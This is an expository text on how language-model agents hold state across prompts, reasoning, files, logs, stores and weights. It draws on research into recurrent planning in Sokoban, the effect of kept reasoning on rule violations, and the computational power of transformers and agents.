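A language-model agent can carry forward a summary of an old conversation, text files, a log, a searchable database and, in some products, its own earlier reasoning. The harness, rather than the model, usually stores all of this. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts and runs its tools.

### The read, act and write loop

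Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes one step of such an agent as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).$$

First, $R$ searches the memory $M_t$ for anything relevant to the input $x_t$, such as a customer's message. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with weights $\theta$, then chooses an action based on the input, the retrieved text and the current goals $g_t$. Finally, $U$ computes the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$.

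This is Wooldridge's state machine with a search between the state and the action. The model acts only on what the search returns, so *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one symbol for the whole store and another for the part retrieved at a given step. In one of Du's examples, a user asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs a crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for similar wording may return something else, and the agent then behaves as if the log were no longer in memory, even though it is.

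The update $U$ can append new entries, summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and delete. Suppose a user corrects the agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. $U$ might replace the three records with the single note "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". The note is shorter and easier to use, but if the corrections came from three colleagues sharing an account, the agent can no longer find that out.

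In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the memory update into forming new memories and merging them into the old ones. They point out that an agent need not read and write memory at every step. Some systems search their memory only at the start of a task, so a note written halfway through has no effect until the next task. Their model leaves out the reasoning inside the policy, which counts as memory only if the agent stores it afterwards.

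Systems also differ in how they select what to keep. Some follow a fixed rule, such as summarising after every ten turns. MemGPT gives the model commands for storing and searching information and lets it choose when to use them. Agentic Memory uses reinforcement learning to train the model to store, update, summarise and discard information. Du reports that such training can teach a model to summarise before its prompt is full.

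### An inventory

The table shows the usual arrangement for each place where an agent can keep state.

| Place | Who writes it | Who can read it | Survives a new session? | How it gets shorter | Can the recorded history restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activations | The network, at every step | Anyone with access to the machine's memory | No | Fixed size; a restart clears them | Yes, by replaying the inputs through the same network |
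| Prompt | The harness | The model and the operator, except for encrypted parts | No, unless the harness reloads it | Cutting or summarising old text | Yes, if the record includes any summaries |
| Written reasoning | The model | The provider; users often see a summary or nothing | Usually not | The provider drops or compresses it | Not from messages and actions alone |
| Notes and task files | The application, at the model's request; often people too | The agent and anyone with access to the folder | Yes | Editing, deletion, expiry | Yes, if the record includes every change |
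| Logs and version history | The harness and version-control software | The operator; the agent if the harness allows it | Yes | Deletion after a set time | A complete log is the recorded history |
| Searchable stores | The memory software or the model | The operator; the model sees search results | Yes | Merging, expiry, deletion | Raw records yes, summaries not always |
| Changing weights | A training program | Anyone with the file, though few can interpret it | Yes | Return to an older copy, or retraining | Only by repeating the training exactly |

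Developers sometimes say they have reset an agent when they open a new session with an empty prompt, but the state listed in four of the seven rows survives. A full reset returns the agent to its starting internal state, so it must also restore the files, stores, weights and any log the agent reads.

### Activations and the prompt

A recurrent network computes its new activations from the old ones and the latest observation. Clearing the activations erases any information the agent hasn't stored elsewhere.

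Most large language models also save activations to run faster. The model uses the activations for all earlier tokens to choose the next one, and saving them avoids computing them again. Some providers do this across requests, as Waites describes. The developer marks a point in the prompt, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the saved activations at about a tenth of the cost. Deleting the saved activations makes the next reply slower and more expensive but doesn't change its probabilities, apart from rounding errors. Internal state must be able to affect later actions, so the text counts as internal state but the saved activations don't.

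OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, a developer can resend the whole history with every new message, or send only the new message and the ID of the previous response, in which case OpenAI's server looks up the rest. OpenAI charges for all the earlier text either way, because the model has to process it again. It keeps responses for 30 days by default, while stored conversations have no such limit. Because this history can be kept on OpenAI's server, two copies of the mail agent can run identical code on identical machines and still have different memories.

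Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one request. As the prompt nears this limit, the harness has to remove something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers "context editing", which clears old tool calls and their results. OpenAI offers compaction. When the prompt passes a threshold, the server produces an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning in fewer tokens, and the developer can delete what came before it. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anyone can check a plain-text summary, but nobody at the firm running the mail agent can read this item, even though the firm holds it and it affects what the agent does.

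Repeated summaries tend to lose details that come up only once. In an example from Waites, a user tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport but omit the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the information that should stop it from giving them. Waites proposes "pinning", in which the user or the agent marks a document and the harness copies it word for word into every shortened prompt.

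The model may be unable to tell that any of this has happened. Just after the harness had compacted an agent's prompt, Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent said no, and explained the summary in its prompt as a briefing from the system at the start of the conversation. The harness had replaced the agent's memory between two turns, but nothing in the new prompt recorded the change. When Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly.

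### Written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Whether this text becomes state depends on the provider's software. In August 2025, Anthropic's system removed earlier reasoning before the next turn, according to its *Understanding the context window*. OpenAI says its models before GPT-5.6 also left out earlier reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models include it by default. Developers can choose either behaviour on models that support both.

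Suppose a user asks an assistant to think of a number, and the model picks 7 in its reasoning. If the provider removes the reasoning after that turn, the assistant loses the 7 and is like the host with no secret number. If the provider keeps the reasoning, the assistant can check each guess against the 7. The visible conversation may be the same in both cases.

The model's reasoning is the place in the table closest to Alexander's private memory. The match is not exact, because the provider can still read the reasoning and other parties can influence it through the messages they send. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning to developers. Anthropic returns it in encrypted blocks, which the developer's program sends back with the next message. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the text by default, though a developer can ask for a summary.

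Developers can't freely edit or move these blocks. Anthropic signs each one and binds it to the conversation so far. For some accounts, the system returns an error if the text before a block has changed. The developer can then remove the block and continue. OpenAI lets models reuse reasoning only within the same family, so a firm that switches its agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 mid-job keeps the messages but loses the reasoning, and a log of messages and actions would not show the loss.

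### Notes and task files

An agent can keep notes in ordinary files. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues a command to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file in a memory folder, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. The developer chooses where to store the files and can read or change them. The application can refuse a command, limit the size of a file, or delete files that have gone unopened for a long time.

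Anthropic automatically adds instructions to the prompt for the model to look in this folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment". A reset would erase any progress the model hasn't written down.

For programming projects that take many sessions, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* has the first session create a start-up script, a progress file and a version-controlled copy of the code. Each later session makes some progress and leaves an update for the next. The *Memory tool* guide also recommends a checklist of features, each marked complete only after the agent has tested it end to end. If a session wrongly marks the login page as finished, the next session starts with an empty prompt and has little reason to check.

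A log of every file operation is enough to rebuild the notes. But if somebody edits a file by hand, as the firm's staff might do with the mail agent's list of invoices, the agent's log will not contain the change. Section 6 discusses what happens when other people can alter an agent's memory.

### Logs and version history

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs long-lived agents for customers. The first version kept the event log (which Anthropic calls the session), the harness and the agent's working files in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then separated the three. The session is now in its own store, and software can only add events to it.

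If the harness crashes, a new copy fetches the log and continues from the last event. Engineers call such a harness "stateless" because nothing inside it needs to survive a crash. The model doesn't need to store any state either. The complete agent still has a memory, because every new harness reads the old log.

A log of this kind is close to the theorists' history, but the model doesn't take all of it as input. Anthropic warns that "the session is not Claude's context window". The harness selects stretches of the log, for example the events just before an error, and may rearrange them before putting them in the prompt. It can restore a message it has removed from the prompt only if a copy exists elsewhere. A log that nobody reads back is not part of the agent's internal state.

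Version-control software such as Git keeps earlier versions of files with a description of each change. A coding agent that starts with an empty prompt can use this history to find out what the previous session did, or to restore a file that the session broke. Git can't recover work that the session never committed.

### Searchable stores

When an agent has too many notes to read through, it needs a way to search them. Du describes several kinds of store. In a vector store, software turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returns the records whose numbers are closest to the query's. This works for millions of records, but the most similar records may not show what caused the present problem. A database with tables can answer questions such as "which calls to this service failed in the last seven days?", if someone planned the tables in advance. Voyager, an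 agent that plays Minecraft, stores working code and runs it again on similar tasks.

Luo and colleagues classify memory stores by how far their contents are abstracted from the original events. An agent can save each run as it happened, save a critique of the run, or draw a general rule from many runs. One can reconstruct the history from the saved runs but not from the rule. Abstraction also makes deletion harder, because if a customer asks the operator to erase her messages, the operator can delete them, but a rule that the agent drew partly from them will remain unless someone finds and removes it.

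The designer chooses how long a store lasts. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems by clearing the memory after each task in some tests, and in others keeping it across related tasks and clearing it before moving to an unrelated group. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which agents can keep memory across sessions, and quotes a customer whose document-checking agents use it to recognise problems they have met before.

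### Weights that change in use

The weights of a neural network are also state if they change while the agent is working. A simple example is a spam filter that adjusts its weights whenever the user moves a message out of the junk folder. Those corrections affect how it behaves later, even if it deletes the messages straight away.

An agent can keep state in its model's weights, which Hu and colleagues call parametric memory. They also list latent memory, which is held in activations, and token-level memory, which is held in discrete units such as text. In most current agents, the language model's weights don't change during a job. Luo and colleagues assume this when they define agent memory as an external store that connects a model's frozen knowledge to a changing world.

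Deleting one fact from the weights is difficult because training spreads each example's effects over many numbers. The operator can restore an older copy of the weights, which also undoes everything the agent learned since, or retrain without the example. Recovering the weights from a log requires the starting weights, the training data in the right order, and any random numbers the training program used.

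### A fixed function inside a state machine

A language model with fixed weights assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies whenever it gets the same prompt. Write $f$ for this function, $i$ for everything the harness has stored, and $o$ for the latest message. The harness builds a prompt $b(i, o)$, draws a reply $y$ from the model, and updates what it has stored:

$$y \sim f\big(b(i, o)\big), \qquad i' = u(i, o, y).$$

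Only $i$ changes from one step to the next. When the first request for order 118 arrives, the mail agent's prompt contains that request, and the model replies with a command to send the invoice. The harness adds the request and the command to its list. When an identical request arrives, the prompt contains the first request, the command and the second request. This is a different input to $f$, so the model can reply that the invoice has already gone out.

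The same thing happens on a smaller scale within each reply. The model gives probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A reply of 500 tokens typically takes about 500 passes through the same function.

As with the "sent" folder, whether an agent is memoryless depends on where one draws its boundary. A model alone, observing the whole prompt, has a memoryless policy, while a model and harness together, observing only the latest message, have internal state. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Wang and colleagues call language models stateless because they count the context window as the model's input. Waites counts it as the model's memory, and so writes that a model "is not a memoryless process" and puts its memory at 200,000 tokens or more.

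Waites, writing in March 2026 on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, treats the conversation as a feedback channel, in which the history that comes out of one call goes into the next. Mathematicians call this kind of connection a trace, a term from the theory of traced monoidal categories, which provides an algebra for diagrams with feedback loops. The user sees only messages going in and replies coming out, and a message alone doesn't determine its reply.

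Waites adds a second loop for compaction. A separate program tracks how many tokens are in use. When the count gets too high, the program pauses the agent, replaces the conversation with a summary, and lets the agent continue. The commands to do this travel in the second loop, separate from the conversation in the first. A model of this agent that updates its state only when a message arrives would leave out the second loop.

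Some AI alignment writers go further and say that a policy on its own is not an agent. A policy is a function, and a function does nothing until something runs it repeatedly and connects its inputs and outputs to a world. On this view, a file of weights on a disk is not an agent, although the system that runs it might be. One objection is that an agent would then stop being an agent whenever somebody switched it off. Defenders can accept this and add that a sleeping person is different, because the brain keeps running and an alarm can wake the person. Abel and colleagues, by contrast, treat an agent and a history-based policy as the same thing. The choice of words makes little difference for predicting behaviour, but someone looking for an agent's memory has to examine the running system, because the file of weights doesn't contain the conversation or the notes.

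### A practical test

To find out whether a memoryless policy can describe an agent, give the agent the same current input after different pasts and compare the probabilities of its actions. If there are two pasts $h$ and $h'$, an input $x$ and an action $a$ with

$$P(a \mid h, x) \neq P(a \mid h', x),$$

then no function of $x$ alone describes the agent.

To test whether an agent's past changes its response to the current input, the tester first has to decide what counts as that input. For a chat assistant, it could be the latest message or the whole prompt. Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the agent with the same past, since earlier trials would otherwise become part of that past. Anything else the agent can observe, such as the time, should also be the same. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two different replies don't show that the past made the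 difference. Telling a 50% chance of an action from a 60% chance takes about 390 trials after each past, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if no difference appears, an untried past might still produce one.

A simple thermostat that turns the heater on below 20°C responds to 18°C the same way whether the day was warm or cold. Many real thermostats use two thresholds so that the heater doesn't keep switching on and off. Suppose the heater comes on below 19°C and goes off above 21°C. At 20°C, it is on if the room has warmed from 18°C and off if the room has cooled from 22°C. This thermostat stores one bit of state, so a memoryless policy whose only input is the temperature can't describe it.

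A spam classifier with fixed weights that sees only the current email gives that email the same probabilities whatever it labelled before, so the memoryless model fits it exactly. The model does not fit a spam filter that learns from the user's corrections, even though the two programs may look the same on any one day.

For a chat assistant without saved memory, the test detects state within a conversation but not between conversations. "Can you make it shorter?" gets a different reply after a poem than after a contract, but if the user opens a new conversation with "Suggest something for dinner", last week's conversations don't affect the reply. With saved memory, they can. If the user mentioned a nut allergy last week, the assistant may now be less likely to suggest satay. It may also store the allergy but fail to retrieve it for this question, and then the test detects no difference until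 someone asks a question that makes the assistant retrieve it.

A tester has to compare several steps of a long-running coding agent, because the first action alone can be misleading. Suppose the tester opens a new session and types "Continue with the project". An agent that follows Anthropic's instruction will look in its memory folder first, whatever it did last week. It will then work on the login page, or move on to the payment page if the progress file there lists the login page as finished.

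The tester can then find which place holds the state by restoring one at a time. If the difference disappears when the tester restores the original progress file, the agent was relying on that file. If it remains, the tester can restore the code and its version history next, and then start a new conversation on the provider's server. If the agent keeps the same fact in two places, restoring either one alone changes nothing, so the tester has to restore both.

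## Do agents use their state to remember or to compute?

If an agent's response to the same input depends on what happened earlier, it has internal state, but this doesn't show what the state is for. The state may record something the agent can no longer observe, such as whether an invoice has been sent. It may also hold unfinished work on information the agent can still observe, like the running total a person keeps while adding up a long column of figures.

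An agent that sees the full state of an MDP can act optimally without memory, but this result assumes no limit on computation per step. A neural network can do only a fixed amount of computation per step, so when a problem needs more, the network has to carry intermediate results over to later steps.

### A puzzle with nothing hidden

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The whole board is visible and nothing happens by chance. An agent could therefore play perfectly by choosing each move from the current board alone, but working out the right move can take a lot of computation.

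*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) both study the internal workings of networks trained to play Sokoban. Both use a 2019 design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). In Taufeeque and colleagues' setup, each level has four boxes and four targets. The reward is 10 for finishing, minus 0.1 for every step, so faster solutions score higher.

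The network has three layers, each of which keeps 64 numbers for every square of the board. At each step, every layer receives an encoding of the current board. The layers run one after another, and the output of the third goes back into the first. The network runs this loop three times before it chooses a move, which makes nine layers of computation in a row. The next step starts from the numbers the layers hold at the end of this one.

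To find out what these numbers represent, both teams trained linear probes. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one square for each possible answer to a question, then picks the answer with the highest sum. The most useful question was which way the agent would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. The experimenters can label the correct answers only after the episode ends, so a successful probe has to predict the agent's future behaviour.

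Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed pushes and false alarms, was 86.4%. Bush and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict moves by working out the solution itself from a copy of the board. They gave other probes the board instead of the network's activations, and these did far worse, so the plan was already in the network's state.

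### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also changed the state and watched what the agent did. Let $h$ be the numbers at a square and $p$ the probe's weights for one answer, say "up". Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to $h$ that raised the score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, p.$$

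They also set the scores of the other four answers to zero. The agent then pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Some of the failures were reasonable because the new direction would have left the box stuck against a wall. When the experimenters tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Similar edits to the agent's own walking route worked in only 7.1% of cases, although a probe could predict that route fairly well. The network seems to store its plan mainly as a set of box pushes.

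Once the edits stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. It could do so because it receives the board again at every step, even when its state contains a bad entry.

The teams differ on how the network forms a plan. Bush and colleagues describe something like a search that extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and drops routes that turn out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network scores several plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this finding.

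### More time with the same board

During a thinking step, the agent sees the same board again and its chosen move has no effect, so it learns nothing new about the level. But six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. The probes showed the plan getting longer and more accurate during these steps. The agent could solve some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in those levels.

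More thinking steps didn't always help. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. One level from another collection was solvable with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more, while a different level needed 128.

The agent also takes extra time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it began without touching a box, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. On the hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96% per step during these circles, compared with 0.60% at the same points in other episodes.

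This comparison is weak evidence by itself. Plans at the start of a circle had an average score of 51%, against 68% elsewhere, so they had more room to improve. Taufeeque and colleagues got better evidence by holding the agent still when it was about to walk a circle, for the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then took the same path as before for 30 steps or more. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level also removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained a version with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, it replaced much of its pacing with standing still.

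### Why a map from board to move misdescribes the agent

Suppose someone fits a memoryless policy to this agent's recorded games, so that it chooses each move from the current board alone. Walking in a circle returns the board to its starting position, so a deterministic policy would repeat the circle until time ran out, whereas the real agent stops circling and starts moving the boxes.

A randomising policy without memory could leave the circle by luck, but its chance of leaving would be the same on every visit to that board, whereas the real agent's chance depends on how far it has developed its plan. A memoryless policy could not gain anything from thinking steps, because the same board always produces the same action probabilities.

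A history-based policy can describe the agent, even though six extra copies of the same picture contain no new information about the puzzle. The number of copies matters only because it shows how long the network has been working. The Execution Information Requirement, which counts the bits an agent must retain from its past, is zero here because the board alone determines which moves are best. A designer who used this measure to size the agent's memory would give it none and lose the benefit of the extra computing time.

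Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network without recurrence that starts its computation from scratch at every step. A probe could read its plan about as well as the DRC's, with an F1 score of 84.5%, so an agent can plan without carrying anything forward. But the ResNet has to complete its plan within one pass. Further steps didn't improve the plan, and the network can't use thinking steps. The ResNet solved 59.4% of medium levels and the DRC solved 76.6%, although the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters. The two networks differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the state that the DRC carries forward.

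### Writing reasoning and keeping it

A language-model agent can extend its computation by writing text before it acts. If the harness keeps the text, the agent can also read it later as a record. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separated these two uses in a task where the full history of events stayed in the prompt.

The agent manages three log files and a report. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The first message lists all the locks. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one file between locked and unlocked. The job announces which file it switched, but not the file's new state. The agent can always work out the current state by going through the record. For example, a file that starts locked and is switched twice is locked again.

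Mouseli and Moayedi varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. They then counted how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the rates were:

| Condition | Eight turns | Sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Fresh reasoning each turn, old reasoning deleted | about 1.9% | 4.6% |
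| Fresh reasoning each turn, old reasoning kept | about 1.4% | 1.7% |

In the short runs, nearly all the benefit came from fresh reasoning. Keeping old reasoning cut the rate by a further 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. In the long runs, keeping it cut the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.1. Going through a longer record takes more work, so keeping an earlier conclusion saves more.

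The agent in the second row still has a scratchpad within each turn, because the harness deletes the text only after the command. The experiment therefore compares state that lasts for one decision with state that lasts for the whole job.

### Notes that go out of date

Old conclusions helped most when the model couldn't reason afresh. When Qwen3-8B made 400 saved decisions without fresh reasoning, keeping all the earlier text reduced its violations from 21 to 5. Part of this drop came from the model attempting fewer moves, which avoids violations but leaves files unarchived.

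A conclusion the agent keeps can also become false. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 moments when the agent had correctly described a file as unlocked in an earlier reply, and then had the background job lock the file. The agent that didn't reason moved the newly locked file in 10 of the 75 cases when its earlier replies were removed, and in 31 when they were kept. The prompt included the announcement of the lock in both conditions, but the agent acted on its outdated reply when that was kept.

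Fresh reasoning made the agent respond to such announcements more often, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases when it had both notes and fresh reasoning. In all 21, the file's status had also flipped earlier, and the model wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. In a second run, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell new ones from old ones cut the errors from 26 to 13.

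Programmers call this a stale cache. A program stores the result of a calculation to save time, the inputs change, and the program keeps using the old result. Programmers usually fix this by recomputing the result or marking it as invalid when an input changes. The Sokoban network updates its plan from the current board at every step, whereas a written note stays the same until something rewrites it.

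### What the reasoning contributes

One might suppose that the model only needs to know which files are locked. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi completed 400 saved prompts from Qwen3-8B in several ways:

| Text placed before the command | Attempts | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| A correct table of every lock | 101 | 32 | 32% |
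| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

Extra length had no effect, so the benefit depended on the content. More surprisingly, the model still moved files that the table listed as locked, even though the table did all the tracking for it. The model also tried to move more files, so the number of violations went up.

Most of the errors in the original runs were of this kind. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it broke the rule 112 times on log files. In 106 of those cases, the record stated that the file was locked, and nothing had changed that since. The model had little to reconstruct, but it failed to connect the stated fact with the rule. When it reasoned, it made that connection.

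The agent's commands also followed the reasoning when the reasoning was wrong. In another test, the experimenters inserted reasoning written for a copy of the history in which one locked file was unlocked. The agent then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but never did so with its own reasoning.

These results come from a small task and two models from the same developer, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The second model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap: 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. The reasoning agent also did far more computation per turn, and the main comparison doesn't control for this.

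The paper's title fits a setting in which the agent loses no information, but in Mehrotra and colleagues' memory tests, the models failed because numbers they needed were missing. Real agents face both situations. The mail agent can work out from a full prompt whether an invoice was sent, but it can't recover old messages by reasoning once the harness has cut them.

### Why writing adds computing power

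A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation, but not a longer sequence of steps that each depend on the last. Writing a token and reading it back lengthens that sequence by another pass through the layers.

Some jobs seem to need a long chain. To follow five cups through a series of swaps, the obvious method is to update their order after every swap. A single lock is easier, because one can count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Complexity theorists group problems by the resources that a computer needs as the input grows, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used these groups to measure what written steps add:

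| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that a parallel circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About $\log n$ | At most L, the problems that need very little working memory |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some more |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

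Tracking the cups belongs in the third row, because a finite-state machine can do it with one state for each of the 120 orders. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

In their proof of what the steps make possible, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer can't go back and change a token, so it has no rewritable tape. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then looks up what the head last wrote there.

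This lookup needs a way to test whether two positions are equal. Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, computes averages. At token $i$ the position $x$ is therefore available only as $x/i$, with a different denominator at each token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator with a "layer-norm hash", which turns the pair $(x/i, 1/i)$ into

$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\, 1,\, -x,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2(x^2+1)}}.$$

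This has length 1 and doesn't depend on $i$. For two positions $q$ and $k$,

$$\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k) = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$.

The formula also shows how much numerical precision the proof requires. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, the product falls short of 1 by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, so ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish it from 1. The proof therefore lets the precision of every number grow with the length of the run. It also assumes that attention puts its weight entirely on the best-matching tokens, and it slightly changes the standard design in two other places. The construction specifies the model's weights, which training may never find. Finally, the result for P allows more steps than anyone could run in practice.

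### Which parts rest on conjecture

The table lists theorems about the idealised model, but some conclusions people draw from it depend on unproven assumptions. A transformer that writes nothing can't simulate every finite-state machine if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. One that writes a logarithmic number of steps can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets connects two places if L is smaller than NL, which contains that problem. It also can't solve the hardest problems in P if L is smaller than P. Merrill and Sabharwal took all three assumptions as standard conjectures.

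AI systems have recently settled several questions in this area. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two companies had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about the running time of hard problems. Neither result settles any of the three conjectures above. But many theorists had also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation is a reason to remember that results based on these conjectures are conditional.

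A third result affects a side remark in the paper. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about $n$ written steps are enough to parse every context-free language, a class that includes most of the syntax of programming languages, only if parsing can be done in about $n^2$ time. The best known parsing method takes as long as multiplying matrices, about $n^\omega$. Many theorists expected $\omega$ to be 2, which would have brought this method down to about $n^2$ time. Aaronson (2026) reported on 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that OpenAI has proved $\omega$ is exactly $9/4$, so the method takes about $n^{2.25}$ time. The proof doesn't rule out a faster parser that works some other way.

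Some limits don't depend on a conjecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with fixed precision and ordinary attention stays within a still smaller class, AC⁰, even with a logarithmic number of written steps. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that circuits in AC⁰ can't determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so such a transformer can't track the state of even a single lock through arbitrarily many flips.

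None of this explains why Qwen3-8B failed with three flips in eight turns. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and a fixed transformer with suitable weights could handle every case of that size in one pass. The failures show that the model had learned to do much less without writing than its architecture allows.

### Agents as Turing machines

Two 2026 papers move the stored work out of the model and into the agent's external memory. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) starts with a language model that has a fixed-size context window. This model is a finite-state machine, because a finite set of tokens allows only finitely many possible windows and, with deterministic output, the next window depends only on the current one and any new input.

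By this standard a laptop is also a finite-state machine, because its memory and disk are finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 200,000 tokens has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible full windows. The limit is real, but it doesn't predict failure on any job of ordinary size.

Viriyasuthee then gives the model an external graph of notes that can grow without limit. The model reads one note and a few of its neighbours, writes a reply or adds a note, and moves on without carrying anything over itself. This system is Turing complete, so it can do any computation a Turing machine can. In the proof, each note stands for one cell of the tape and stores a symbol, the machine's state and a direction. The directions show which neighbour the model came from, and that neighbour holds the current state. A memoryless function can therefore run any program if it can store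 its progress in the environment, much as the mail agent relied on the "sent" folder.

An agent's computational power also depends on how it can use its notes. Many agents split a task into subtasks, finish each one and pass the result back up. If such an agent can't look up earlier results elsewhere in the tree of subtasks, and each task has a limited number of subtasks, it is only as powerful as a finite-state machine with a stack. Viriyasuthee places ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning with tool use, in this group. An agent in this group becomes Turing complete if it can look up its past results by label and the supply of labels is unlimited. Letting the model save and reopen files by name is not enough, because a model with a fixed context window can write only finitely many names. The software that stores the results has to create the labels and keep track of them.

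The weaker agent also recomputes shared results every time it needs them, so it takes over 500 million operations to complete 30 tasks that each depend on all the earlier ones. If an agent can look results up, the number of operations grows only as $N^2 \log N$ for $N$ tasks.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. For example, it can't correctly compute $1 + 1 + \dots + 1$ for every number of terms. At fixed precision, the codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length, the model can't distinguish sums with different numbers of terms, even though their answers differ.

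Perfect precision doesn't fully remove the problem. In a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token in an input of length $n$, other than the last, changes the output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. But changing one digit of a long sum changes the correct answer, so at some length the model can no longer favour the right output by any fixed margin. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with infinite precision could be Turing complete if it needs no such margin.

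This only seems to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, whose transformers can solve every problem in P, including addition, because the two papers make different idealising assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow with the input and let attention put all its weight on one token, however many there are. Qiao and colleagues keep precision fixed in one theorem, and in the other they use ordinary attention, which always gives every token some weight.

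An agent built from fixed-precision transformers avoids the limit. In Qiao and colleagues' design, one transformer decides whether to stop or what to do next, and another carries out a small operation. Simple tools read and write the memory. Each cycle performs one step of a Turing machine, so a computation of $t$ steps takes at most $t + 1$ rounds of decisions. The transformers don't need long chains of reasoning, because the memory holds the intermediate result.

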